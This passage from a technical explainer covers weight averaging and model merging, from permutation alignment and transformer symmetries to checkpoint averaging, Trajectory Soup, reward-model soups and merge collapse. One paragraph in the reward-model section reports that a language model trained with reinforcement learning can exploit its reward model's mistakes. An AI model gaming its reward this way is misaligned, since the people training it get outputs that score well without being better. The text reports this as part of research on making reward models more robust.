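With a correlation of 0.28, the variance is 0.64σ², so the standard deviation falls to 80% of its old value. If every layer reduced it by the same factor, about 11% would remain after ten layers, and the last layers would give almost the same output for every image.

Jordan and colleagues described this variance collapse in 2022 and proposed a correction called REPAIR. It rescales the input u of each selected unit in the averaged network:

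u_new = (u − mean(u)) / std(u) · ½(std_A + std_B) + ½(mean_A + mean_B)

Here std is the standard deviation over the training data, and the subscripts refer to the matched units in the two original networks. Suppose those units have standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.4 and means of 1 and 3, while the averaged unit has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1.2. If an image gives the averaged unit an input of 1.7, that input is one standard deviation above the mean. REPAIR changes it to 1 · 2.2 + 2 = 4.2, where 2.2 and 2 are the averages of the original units' standard deviations and means.

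REPAIR needs a pass over training data but no further training. For networks that already use batch normalization, recomputing the stored statistics has the same effect, as in stochastic weight averaging. Git Re-Basin had worked only on networks with layer normalization, another way of rescaling signals. Jordan and colleagues extended it to networks with batch normalization or no normalization. The averaged network often still performed worse than the originals.

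Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, looked for the cause of the collapse. They split a layer's output into a part that depends on the image, f(x) − f(0), and a fixed part, f(0), which comes from the biases (constants that each unit adds to its input). They first studied eight-layer networks without ReLU units, trained on MNIST, where the two parts are easy to separate. When they averaged two such networks, the image-dependent part shrank towards zero from layer to layer, while the fixed part grew until it was larger.

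Averaging makes most weights smaller because weights with opposite signs partly cancel, and this shrinking explains much of the effect. If averaging shrinks every layer's weights to 70% of their size, the signal from the image is multiplied by 0.7 at each of eight layers, which leaves 6% of it. A bias in the last layer passes through no further weights, so the shrinking hardly affects it. When Qu and Horvath scaled the image signal back up to make up for the smaller weights, it faded much less.

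Qu and Horvath also found that networks merge more easily if they have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and that the early layers matter most. Their method for preserving the signals in these layers gives up some efficiency, but it produced merged VGG16 networks that beat both originals on CIFAR-10 without further training. They describe this as a first. The rescaling can turn a bad average into a good one, but the average rarely beats the original networks.

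### Width without reordering

If width helps only by offering more orders to choose from, widening a network without reordering it should be useless. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that it works surprisingly well. They trained pairs of networks from different random weights and averaged them as they were. The accuracy of the average rose steadily with the width until it was close to that of the originals. These are the accuracy barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs:

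| Network | Data | Width | Accuracy lost without reordering (points) | Accuracy lost with weight matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Reordering made the average worse in three of the four cases, although the results varied a lot between pairs. Randomly ordering the units before averaging did little damage.

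A wider version of the two-unit network shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four hidden units. Network A uses the first two, with incoming and outgoing weights both equal to (1, −1, 0, 0). Network B uses the last two, with both equal to (0, 0, 1, −1). Both networks compute x. Their average has incoming and outgoing weights of (½, −½, ½, −½) and computes x/2. The output keeps the right shape because the two networks use different hidden units and so do not interfere with each other.

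Ito and colleagues show that wide networks approximately follow this pattern. When the average is a fraction λ of A and 1 − λ of B, the output of layer ℓ is about

λ^ℓ · f_ℓ(A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · f_ℓ(B)

where f_ℓ(A) and f_ℓ(B) are the outputs of the same layer in the two networks. In the example, the second layer gives ¼x + ¼x, which is x/2. The average then behaves like an output ensemble whose scores are too small. The size of the scores does not affect which class has the highest one, so the accuracy is unharmed, but the loss goes up because the network is not confident enough. Multiplying the scores by a constant corrects this. Ito and colleagues chose the constant on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest, and the barrier in the loss fell to almost zero in the widest networks.

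They prove that the pattern holds exactly for networks without biases under two conditions. The first, from Zhou and colleagues, is that applying ReLU to the average of two inputs gives the same result as averaging the two outputs. The second is that multiplying one network's weights by the other network's features gives zero. The example meets the second condition because B's outgoing weights are 0 on the units that A uses. In the wide networks, only a small share of units carried much signal, and the active units of two separately trained networks overlapped less as the width grew.

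These idle units depend on weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Ito and colleagues mostly used a strong setting of 0.003. With a weaker setting of 0.0001, large barriers appeared between VGG-11 networks and between ResNet-20 networks, and neither condition held. The result therefore applies to very wide networks trained with strong weight decay on small datasets. The averages also lost between 0.5 and 2.7 points, whereas an ensemble of two networks would normally beat both.

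### The larger symmetry of transformers

Most large networks today are transformers, whose weights can change in many more ways without changing the network's function. A transformer represents text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and an image as a series of patches. In its attention layers, each token collects information from the others. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes a query from one token and a key from another. The product of the query and the key determines how much the first token takes from the second.

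Reordering the heads changes nothing, just as with hidden units. But the weights inside a head can also change together. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every product the same. More generally, a head's query weights W_Q can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M if its key weights W_K are multiplied by the inverse of M, transposed:

(X W_Q M)(X W_K M^(−T))ᵀ = (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ

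where X contains the tokens' representations. The same holds for the weights that determine what information the head passes on. Finally, all layers read from and write to one shared vector for each token. Rotating the coordinates of this vector has no effect if every layer's weights rotate with it and the normalization only rescales the vector's length.

Unlike reorderings, these changes are continuous, so every transformer has infinitely many equivalent versions. Averaging two equivalent versions can fail as badly as averaging two reorderings of the same network. For example, the network a·b·x from the discussion of flatness computes x with weights (1, 1) and also with (10, 0.1), but the average of those weights, (5.5, 0.55), computes 3.025x.

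The set of symmetries depends on how the network encodes the positions of tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the set is much smaller with rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use. This encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, and M must be compatible with the rotations. For a head with 64-number queries, this leaves M with 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

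Researchers aligned transformers by matching the heads and then finding the matrix M that best aligned the internal weights of each matched pair. To test this, they gave parts of a transformer new random weights, trained only those parts with several random seeds, and measured the barriers between the resulting networks. When they replaced only the first attention layer, alignment cut the barrier to between 7% and 12% of its original size. Matching the heads alone left most of the barrier.

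When Tran and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward layers, they found low barriers only on small datasets. They found no low barriers on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after trying many orders of heads and many seeds. They point out that a low-loss line could still exist, because nobody knows how to check that an alignment is the best possible.

### Training the alignment itself

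Theus and colleagues were the first to demonstrate linear mode connectivity for transformers, in 2025. They aligned two networks by weight matching, then used data to improve the alignment. They mixed the networks, measured the mixture's loss, and adjusted one network's symmetry transformations by gradient descent to lower that loss. They did not train the weights themselves, so the adjusted network still computes its original function.

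In June 2026, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to much larger networks by transforming both of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Match the heads and the hidden units by comparing weights, and keep this order from then on.
2. Draw a random batch of data and a random λ between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the current transformations to both networks and mix them with shares λ and 1 − λ.
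4. Adjust both networks' transformations to lower the loss of the mixture, and go back to step 2.

They tested it on vision transformers trained on ImageNet and on Pythia, a family of language models. Each Pythia model comes in two versions, one trained on a large text collection and one on the same collection with duplicates removed. The loss barriers, measured against the plain mean of the two networks' losses, were:

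| Network | No alignment | Weight matching | Method of Theus and colleagues | Transforming both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching alone hardly helped, but training the alignment removed most of the barrier. The barrier also stayed low in larger models, at 0.18 for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, but it was 1.53 for OLMo-7B, another language model. Size alone therefore does not determine the barrier, and Li and Shen suspect that the training data, the starting weights and the course of training also affect it.

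Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks adds no new possibilities, because the mixtures from transforming A with G_A and B with G_B compute the same functions as those from leaving A alone and transforming B with a combination of G_A and G_B. The benefit of transforming both must therefore come from an easier search. Some of the improvement over Theus and colleagues also comes from allowing changes inside the attention heads and from a more stable way of training the transformations. With both of these improvements but only one network transformed, the barrier for ViT-L was 0.71.

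Accuracy can drop a lot even when the barrier is low. The two ViT-L networks score 85.8% and 83.0% on ImageNet, and the worst mixture of their weights scores 69.4%. This is far better than the 0.1% of an unaligned average, but 13.6 points below the weaker network.

For the language models, the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A barrier of 0.18 means about 20% higher perplexity. The two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights have a perplexity of about 13 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the worst mixture of them has 15.7. But a mixture of 10% of one model and 90% of the other has a perplexity below 10, better than either original.

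The gain in the 10% mixtures more likely comes from adaptation to the data than from averaging. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and also measured perplexity there. Each pure model computes the same function whatever the transformation, so only the mixtures can adapt to Wikipedia text. Before alignment, the same 10% mixtures were worse than the originals. Measured from the adapted mixtures near the two ends, the rise to the worst point is about 0.48 instead of 0.18.

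Results on other tasks support this reading. On three multiple-choice tests, the original Pythia with 1 billion weights scored 71.0%, 83.9% and 56.7%, and the aligned mixture scored 56.4%, 64.4% and 37.2%. The first test has two options per question, so the mixture's 56.4% is little better than guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not yet carry over to other tasks, and suggest that training the transformations on more data might help.

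### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a gate that gives each expert a score for each token. The output is a weighted average of all the experts or of the few with the highest scores. Reordering the experts along with their scores doesn't change the output, and neither does adding the same number to every score. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give two experts the same shares of the average as scores of 5 and 3.

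Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, apart from special cases and symmetries inside the experts, these are the only symmetries of such a layer. The shift in scores does not affect the barrier, so only the orders matter. Their method first matches the experts of the two networks by comparing either the gate's weights or the experts' own weights. It then uses weight matching on the units inside each matched pair.

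The method was tested on image classifiers with four experts, which have only 24 possible orders, so every order could be tried. The order the method chose usually ranked among the best five, and it achieved at least 96% of the reduction in the barrier that the best order gave. A wrong order could be almost as bad as no alignment.

Tran and colleagues found low barriers for several types of mixture of experts, on images and on text. But their networks were less independent than two Pythia models are. They took one pre-trained transformer, replaced the feed-forward part of one or more layers with a new mixture of experts, and trained only the new parts, so everything else was identical in both networks. The experiments are good evidence that the method finds the right order, but weaker evidence about mixtures of experts that start entirely from different random weights.

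### Whether alignment gives a better network

Most of these results concern barriers rather than improvements. The clearest measured gain is 0.18 points, which Kiss and colleagues got by mixing 10% of an aligned partner into ResNet-20 networks 16 times the standard width. They chose the 10% share using the training images, so the gain does not come from picking the best share on the test set.

The gain depended on width and on alignment. It was negligible at the standard width, 0.05 points at 4 times that width, and 0.12 points at 8 times, but it was smaller at 32 times than at 16. When Kiss and colleagues moved the same networks towards unaligned partners, accuracy fell by 0.07 points.

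Moving the same distance in a random direction made no difference. Another test used false partners, made by reversing a random half of the weight changes. Each weight moved just as far, but half of them moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell by 0.08 points. A small random disturbance therefore does not explain the gain, and the partner's weights contain something useful.

It is less clear what the partner network contributes. The slightly mixed network gave a new answer on about 120 of the 10,000 test images. It corrected about 60 errors and made about 40 new ones, for a net gain of about 20 images. If the partner had passed on its own knowledge, the corrected answers should match its answers more often than those of an unrelated network. They matched the partner's answer on 41 images and the unrelated network's on 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner acts as a kind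 of informed regularization, but they have not tested this.

The gain was larger in weaker networks. Deleting 95% of the weights cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the same small move then added about 1.5 points. Networks partway through training also gained more than finished ones.

An output ensemble of the same two networks does much better than mixing their weights. The single networks scored 94.95% and 94.97% on held-out images, the best mixture of weights scored 95.16%, and the ensemble scored 95.79%. Averaging the outputs of the mixture and one of the original networks gave 95.85%, only slightly better than the ensemble, and needs just as many runs per input. The networks therefore make different enough errors for an ensemble to gain a lot, but averaging their weights gives only about a quarter of that gain.

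Soups of separately pre-trained language models are close to useless without alignment. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a language model when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. They combined the models in several ways, including soups, for which they describe no alignment step. On three multiple-choice tests, a soup of two models scored 35.4% on average and a soup of four scored 34.7%, while guessing would score about 33%.

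One model with 300 million weights averaged 58.5% on the tests, an output ensemble of two averaged 60.4%, and an ensemble of five averaged 63.0%. Kim and colleagues then distilled an ensemble of eight models into one new model with 300 million weights, trained on a mixture of the real text and text generated by the eight. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. Distillation took about 33 billion tokens of training, ten times as many as training one model in the ordinary way, but no alignment method has yet produced a comparable gain for language models.

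The same researchers also made soups of models with a shared starting point. They took copies of a pre-trained Llama model with 3 billion weights and trained each further on mathematical text. On three mathematics tests, the original model averaged 24.3%, an output ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6%, and a soup of the eight averaged 41.3%.

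## Averaging language models

Averaging the weights of fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained language model often works well, as it did for the eight Llama copies trained on mathematical text. But starting from the same pre-trained weights does not guarantee this, and the clearest counterexample comes from text classifiers.

### Copies that end in different basins

In 2023, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues published *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, a study of BERT copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The copies for each task trained on the same data and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which researchers add to BERT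 for classification.

They compared pairs of copies using the convexity gap, a stricter version of the loss barrier. It is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks, including the whole line. Suppose the losses at four evenly spaced points from one network to the other are 0.6, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.2. Measured from end to end, the barrier is only about 0.02, because a steady fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would give a loss of 0.33 at the third point. Between the second and fourth points, the barrier is 0.15.

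On each task, the copies fell into clusters, with low loss on the line between copies in the same cluster and a loss barrier between copies in different clusters. The clusters also handled unusual sentences differently. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", even though the words are the same. On tests of such cases, one cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, and another relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

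This difference would hardly show up on ordinary test data. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on its standard test examples. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. With the greedy recipe, a tiny difference in accuracy on ordinary test data could therefore decide which strategy the soup ends up with.

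The added final layer may explain some of these barriers, because different random starting weights in that layer also spoiled some of Ramé and colleagues' soups of image classifiers. A language model that generates text keeps its pre-trained output layer during fine-tuning, which removes one possible cause of barriers between its copies.

Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a site for work on AI safety, call this issue path dependence. In a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Different runs reach much the same solution when path dependence is low, but when it is high, the result depends on what a run happens to learn first. The BERT clusters are evidence for path dependence in fine-tuning, since data order and a few random weights were enough to change the model's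 strategy.

The evidence for this is that copies in different clusters gave different answers on the special tests. The barriers alone would not be evidence, because reordering a network's units also creates a barrier without changing its behaviour. A low barrier does not rule out path dependence either, since Lanzillotta and Hofmann saw outputs change along lines where the loss stayed flat.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

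Developers of large language models also average checkpoints from a single pre-training run, where separate basins are not a concern. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025, Tian, Wang and colleagues showed in *WSM* that such averaging has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

Let θ_0 be the weights at the start of the averaging period and u_j the change between checkpoint j − 1 and checkpoint j. Then θ_i = θ_0 + u_1 + … + u_i, and an average with weights w_1, …, w_n that add up to 1 is

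w_1θ_1 + … + w_nθ_n = θ_0 + Σ_j (w_j + … + w_n) · u_j

Averaging three checkpoints with equal weights gives θ_0 + u_1 + ⅔u_2 + ⅓u_3. The later changes count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 multiply the changes by 1, 5/6 and 1/2, which corresponds to a learning rate that falls slowly at first. The match is not exact, because a run with a falling learning rate would have visited different points and computed different changes there.

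Tian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant instead of decaying it at the end of training, and averaged the checkpoints. Compared with the usual schedule, they report gains of 3.5 points on a mathematics test, 2.9 on a programming test and 5.5 on a general knowledge test. The amount of training the averaged checkpoints spanned mattered more than their number.

If averaging replaces learning-rate decay, it should help little after the decay. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that averaging checkpoints of language models with 124 million to 2 billion weights lowered the validation loss while the learning rate was high, and that this advantage faded as the rate fell.

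In one explanation, the loss landscape is like a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. The checkpoints bounce from wall to wall while drifting slowly downstream, and averaging cancels the bouncing. In a small GPT-2 model, the midpoint between two successive checkpoints had a lower loss than either, as expected if they sit on opposite walls. Along the line from one average of eight checkpoints to the next, the loss fell steadily.

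Zhou and colleagues also report that five successive averages lie almost on a straight line, with over 94% of their variation in one direction. This is weak evidence for a river, because each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next, so successive averages have to move in similar directions. Even a random walk in a space with millions of dimensions, averaged the same way, would have about 96% of its variation in one direction.

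Their method gives better evidence. It continues past the last average in that direction, in small steps, for as long as the validation loss stays below its starting value. This lowered the loss in every model they trained. On Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, the last checkpoint had a mean score of 56.88% on four tests, compared with 57.07% for a plain average of checkpoints and 57.47% for the extrapolated network. But the researchers used the mean score on these tests to decide how far to extrapolate, so part of the gain over the plain average comes from that selection.

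SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, made by averaging the last six checkpoints of its pre-training run. The checkpoints were only 25 training steps apart, and later ones counted more in the average. SK Telecom reports that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints alone, but its description of the method includes no figures.

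Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, tried 22 averages near the end of training Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion weights. None of the averages did better on all four of their measures than the checkpoint they had already selected. Two of the measures are accuracies, and the other two are in bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

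| | English, bits per byte (lower is better) | German, bits per byte (lower is better) | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected checkpoint | 0.4390 | 0.3656 | 77.39 | 80.10 |
| Equal average of 13 checkpoints | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.28 | 80.34 |
| 10% of the second-last checkpoint, 90% of the last | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.22 | 80.30 |

The averages were slightly better in German and slightly worse in English. Even the German gain probably has little to do with averaging. The 13 checkpoints come from a stage that started from the selected checkpoint and trained on about 300 billion more tokens. The model in the last row of the table is almost identical to the final checkpoint of that stage, and it scores nearly the same as the average of all 13. Droste and colleagues kept the selected checkpoint.

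The learning rates could explain why the two reports differ. The A.X K2 checkpoints come from a stage in which the rate stayed at a tenth of its peak. For Soofi S, the rate had fallen to a hundredth of its peak before the first of the 13 checkpoints, and it fell to zero during them, so there was less bouncing left for averaging to cancel. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the Soofi S averages also had to beat a carefully chosen checkpoint.

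### Trajectory Soup

Averaging checkpoints from a single run cannot remove an error they all share. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore split the training into several runs and average the weights within and between them. They apply this to mid-training, a stage after pre-training that builds specialised skills and reasoning. In their experience, extending a single mid-training run soon stops helping and can make the model worse.

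The method has four steps:

1. Start several branches from the same pre-trained checkpoint and train each for the same number of tokens on the same data, with a small change to the training recipe.
2. Keep a branch only if its training loss is within 1% of the baseline branch's loss after the same number of tokens.
3. Rank the saved checkpoints of each branch on validation data and average the best K.
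4. Average the resulting networks, one per branch, with equal weights.

With N branches, the result is the unweighted average of N × K checkpoints. Ranking the checkpoints separately in each branch ensures that every branch contributes K of them.

The main model, Ling-3.0-Tiny, has 7.9 billion weights and had already trained on 30 trillion tokens. Each full branch trained on another 600 billion and saved a checkpoint every 25 billion. The five branches were a baseline, one with a different data order, one with a lower learning rate and half the batch size, one with a decaying learning rate, and one with momentum. All five passed the 1% test, so the experiments do not show whether the test would detect a branch that makes the soup worse.

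#### Variance within and between runs

Huang and colleagues explain the method with the quadratic bowl, but split the scatter of the weights into two parts. V_within comes from checkpoints jumping around the centre of their own run, and V_between comes from the centres of different runs lying in different places. With the error common to all runs as the bias, the expected excess loss is then

- for one checkpoint: bias + V_within + V_between
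- for K checkpoints from one run: bias + V_within/K_eff + V_between
- for K checkpoints from each of N runs: bias + V_within/(N · K_eff) + V_between/N

K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints that would reduce the scatter as much as the K real ones do. It is usually smaller than K, because checkpoints from the same run tend to err in the same direction. Suppose V_within is 6, V_between is 3 and K_eff is 3. The scatter then adds 9 to the loss of a single checkpoint, 5 to the loss of an average from one run, and about 1.7 to the loss of an average across three runs. Averaging more checkpoints from a single run can't reduce the added loss below 3, the value of V_between.

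The bias differs across the three lines. Adding lower-ranked checkpoints can move the average away from the minimum. When the total budget is fixed, using more branches makes each one shorter, so they may not train enough. The formula also assumes that the branches are independent, but the main directions in which the five branches moved overlapped somewhat, so they probably share some of their error.

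If extra checkpoints increase the bias, the best number per branch should fall as branches are added, and it roughly did. The best soups had about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total regardless of the number of branches, which is about five to eight per branch with two branches and two or three with five.

#### Results

The scores below are averages over 41 tests after mid-training, and over 16 tests after each network received the same supervised fine-tuning. The one-run average is the best of three branches.

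| | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best checkpoints of one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Soup of final checkpoints, same total tokens | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, same total tokens | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Soup of final checkpoints, three full runs | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, three full runs | 68.96 | 61.52 |

With the same number of training tokens, Trajectory Soup beat the one-run average by 0.17 points after mid-training and by 0.28 after fine-tuning. These margins are smaller than the spread among the one-run averages of the three branches, which ranged from 68.34 to 68.55 after mid-training and from 60.67 to 61.11 after fine-tuning. Comparing with the best of the three puts the new method at a disadvantage, but without repeated experiments it is impossible to tell how much of its lead is chance. On a second model with 2 billion weights,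 the lead at equal tokens was only 0.09 points.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Huang and colleagues describe ranking checkpoints by validation loss, but for these tables they ranked them by validation accuracy. They also used validation accuracy to choose how many branches and checkpoints to report, and acknowledge that it is not fully independent of the final scores. The choice of checkpoints had a large effect. Averaging the last four checkpoints of each of the three full runs, instead of the best four, gave a score of 68.35, below the average of one run.

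The evidence that separate branches help is stronger than the evidence about the budget. In one comparison, every soup had 12 checkpoints, taken either from a single run or from two runs that saved checkpoints half as often, so the number of candidates was the same. The two-run soup scored higher at every token count tested. The best score also rose steadily with the number of full branches, from 68.79 with two to 69.08 with five. Five branches required five times as much mid-training as one and scored about half a point higher than the best one-run average.

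Most of the improvement over an ordinary checkpoint comes from averaging within a run. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to their baseline's unaveraged checkpoints, and it gives a score of 66.92 at 600 billion tokens. Averaging one run's best checkpoints gives 68.55, and adding two more full runs gives 68.96.

As with the CLIP soups, branches that moved in less similar directions gained more from averaging. Across the ten pairs of the five branches, the similarity of their directions correlated with the gain at −0.80. The gain is again measured against the pair's mean score, not the better branch's.

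### Averaged reward models

In reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to give answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. Averaging the weights of several reward models should help if they make different mistakes.

In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pre-trained network, averaged their weights, and used the averaged model to train a language model to summarise texts. Its summaries won 79.4% of comparisons against those of a model trained with a single reward model. Averaging is especially useful here because it avoids running several large reward models on every answer, which would take a lot of compute.

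*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pre-training runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A plain soup cannot use this kind of diversity, however, because its members must share pre-training. Even the better ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting mistakes that all their members made. A soup also gives a single score, so it loses the warning that disagreement among an ensemble's members can provide.

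Averaging soon spread beyond reward models. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models trained with different data or settings at each stage of post-training, including the reward models. Ramé and colleagues followed *WARM* with *WARP*, which averages language models trained with reinforcement learning. Google averaged models from differently configured runs for Gemma 2. These examples show that developers adopted averaging, but they aren't controlled tests of how much it contributed.

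### Ingredients fine-tuned for different tasks

People also merge language models fine-tuned for different tasks, such as mathematics and programming. The changes from fine-tuning can partly cancel, and the merged model can be much worse than the pre-trained model that both started from. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this damage before merging.

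Interference at each weight is measured as the variance of its changes across the specialists. If one specialist raised a weight by 3 and the other lowered it by 1, the average change is 1. The mean of the squared changes is 5 and the square of the average is 1, so the interference is 4. If both had raised it by 1, the average would be the same but the interference would be 0.

A merge adds c times the average change to the pre-trained weights. Before averaging, Lee and colleagues rescale the specialists' changes to the same overall size. With c = 1 and no rescaling, the merge is a plain soup. With K specialists and a mean interference of I, the score is

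c · √(I / K)

This calculation estimates how much noise the merge adds, assuming each specialist's change is a shared useful part plus independent noise. It takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no test data.

Lee and colleagues computed the score for 22 merges from four families of language models. They usually set c to 1/K, so a merge of two specialists added half of their average change. Seven merges were destructive and fifteen were harmless; none fell in between. The score was above a fixed threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and for none of the harmless ones. After fixing the threshold, they predicted the results of 14 merges in advance and got 12 right. Several merging methods try to correct cases where the specialists' changes have opposite signs, but the frequency of these cases was a misleading guide to whether a merge would be destructive.

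The score's successes are less varied than the counts suggest. All seven destructive merges involve models from one family, Qwen2.5, and four of the five that the score caught include that family's programming specialist. The 28 public pairs without a programming specialist that were also scored all fell below half the threshold. The score missed the other two destructive merges. One of these, which combined a mathematics specialist with a finance specialist, got 37.0% on the main tests, against 68.1% for the pre-trained model.

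"Harmless" here means scoring no more than one point below the pre-trained model, which is a different test from beating the best ingredient. The mathematics and programming specialists based on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 averaged 61.5% and 64.8% on the six main tests, compared with 68.0% for the pre-trained model. Adding half of their average weight change to the pre-trained model gave 49.5%, and adding all of it gave 28.8%.

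For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues offer a repair called PRISM. It averages the specialists' changes and then sets every small change to zero and shrinks the rest by a fixed amount, λ. In a layer of n weights,

λ = σ · √(2 ln n)

where σ is the square root of the layer's mean interference. For a layer of a million weights, a change has to be more than 5.3 times σ to survive. So few changes pass this test that the method needs a rule to keep at least 0.1% of them in each weight matrix.

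With PRISM, the merge of the mathematics and programming specialists scored 67.8%, almost the same as the pre-trained model. That is unsurprising, since the repaired change is only 2.2% as large as the plain average. Shrinking the whole average to the same size, without choosing which changes to keep, scored 68.1%. The choice may help a little on programming. In one test of 164 problems, PRISM solved 65.9%, against 62.8% for the pre-trained model (a difference of five problems) and 62.2% for the uniformly shrunken average.

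Lee and colleagues also deliberately created a destructive merge. They continued pre-training two copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. At first the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and after a billion tokens per copy the merge was still harmless. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. Both copies became better at predicting text in their own field, but their merge scored 35.8% on the main tests, 20.3 points below the original model.

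## Soups of graph neural networks

Most of the successful soups so far had ingredients that shared pre-trained weights. Frankle and colleagues found that image classifiers sharing only their random starting weights could not be averaged successfully, except for a small one trained on MNIST. But in *Graph Ladling*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that they trained many copies of a graph neural network from the same random weights, mixed them, and got a network that scored higher than ordinary ones.

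### Message passing

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In Cora, a common benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to sort the papers into seven topics. Each node has a list of features, which in Cora record which words appear in the paper.

A graph neural network computes each node's representation from those of its neighbours. In every layer, a node collects its neighbours' current representations (the "messages"), combines them into one, and uses the result to update its own. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest types, a layer computes

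H^(l) = σ(Â H^(l−1) W^(l))

H^(l−1) has one row of numbers for each node, and H^(0) holds the original features. Multiplying by Â replaces each row with a weighted sum of the node's own row and its neighbours' rows. W^(l) contains the layer's weights, and σ is a function such as ReLU.

All nodes share the same W^(l), so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the graph. A soup of GCNs averages each layer's W^(l) across the ingredients, as with any other network. Â comes from the graph, so it needs no averaging.

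After two layers, a node's representation depends on nodes up to two steps away. More layers would let it use more distant information, but they also make the nodes more alike, which is called over-smoothing. Suppose three nodes form a chain A–B–C and have a single feature with values 1, 0 and 0. Each layer replaces a node's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. The values become 0.50, 0.33 and 0 after one layer, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.17 after two, and 0.35, 0.29 and 0.22 after three. The gap between A and C halves with every layer, so they are almost identical in a deep network. Deep graph networks also have poor gradients during training, and they must compress information from a fast-growing number of nodes into a representation of fixed size.

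On Cora, a 2-layer GCN reached 81.10% accuracy and a 16-layer GCN reached 21.49%. Jaiswal and colleagues list eleven modifications meant to repair deep GCNs, such as skip connections. With 16 or 32 layers, none of them matched the accuracy of the plain 2-layer network.

Widening a graph network, by letting each node take in more neighbours, also causes problems. If every node has ten neighbours, a three-layer network may need a thousand nodes to classify one. GraphSAGE limits this number by training on a random sample of each node's neighbours. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers in 40 subject areas, giving a GraphSAGE network more neighbours increased memory use and slowed training without reliably improving accuracy. Soups are a way to use more computation on a graph network without making it deeper or wider.

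### Graph Ladling

The basic method has three steps:

1. Draw one set of random starting weights and copy it 50 times for a small graph or 30 times for a large one.
2. Train each copy separately, with small differences in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, batch size and random seed.
3. Combine the trained networks with the greedy recipe, but search for the share of each new network. Try the mixtures (1 − α) · soup + α · network, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and replace the soup with a mixture if its validation accuracy is at least as high.

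This version tests about a hundred mixtures per network, or nearly 5,000 for a soup of 50 networks, while the original greedy recipe tests each network once.

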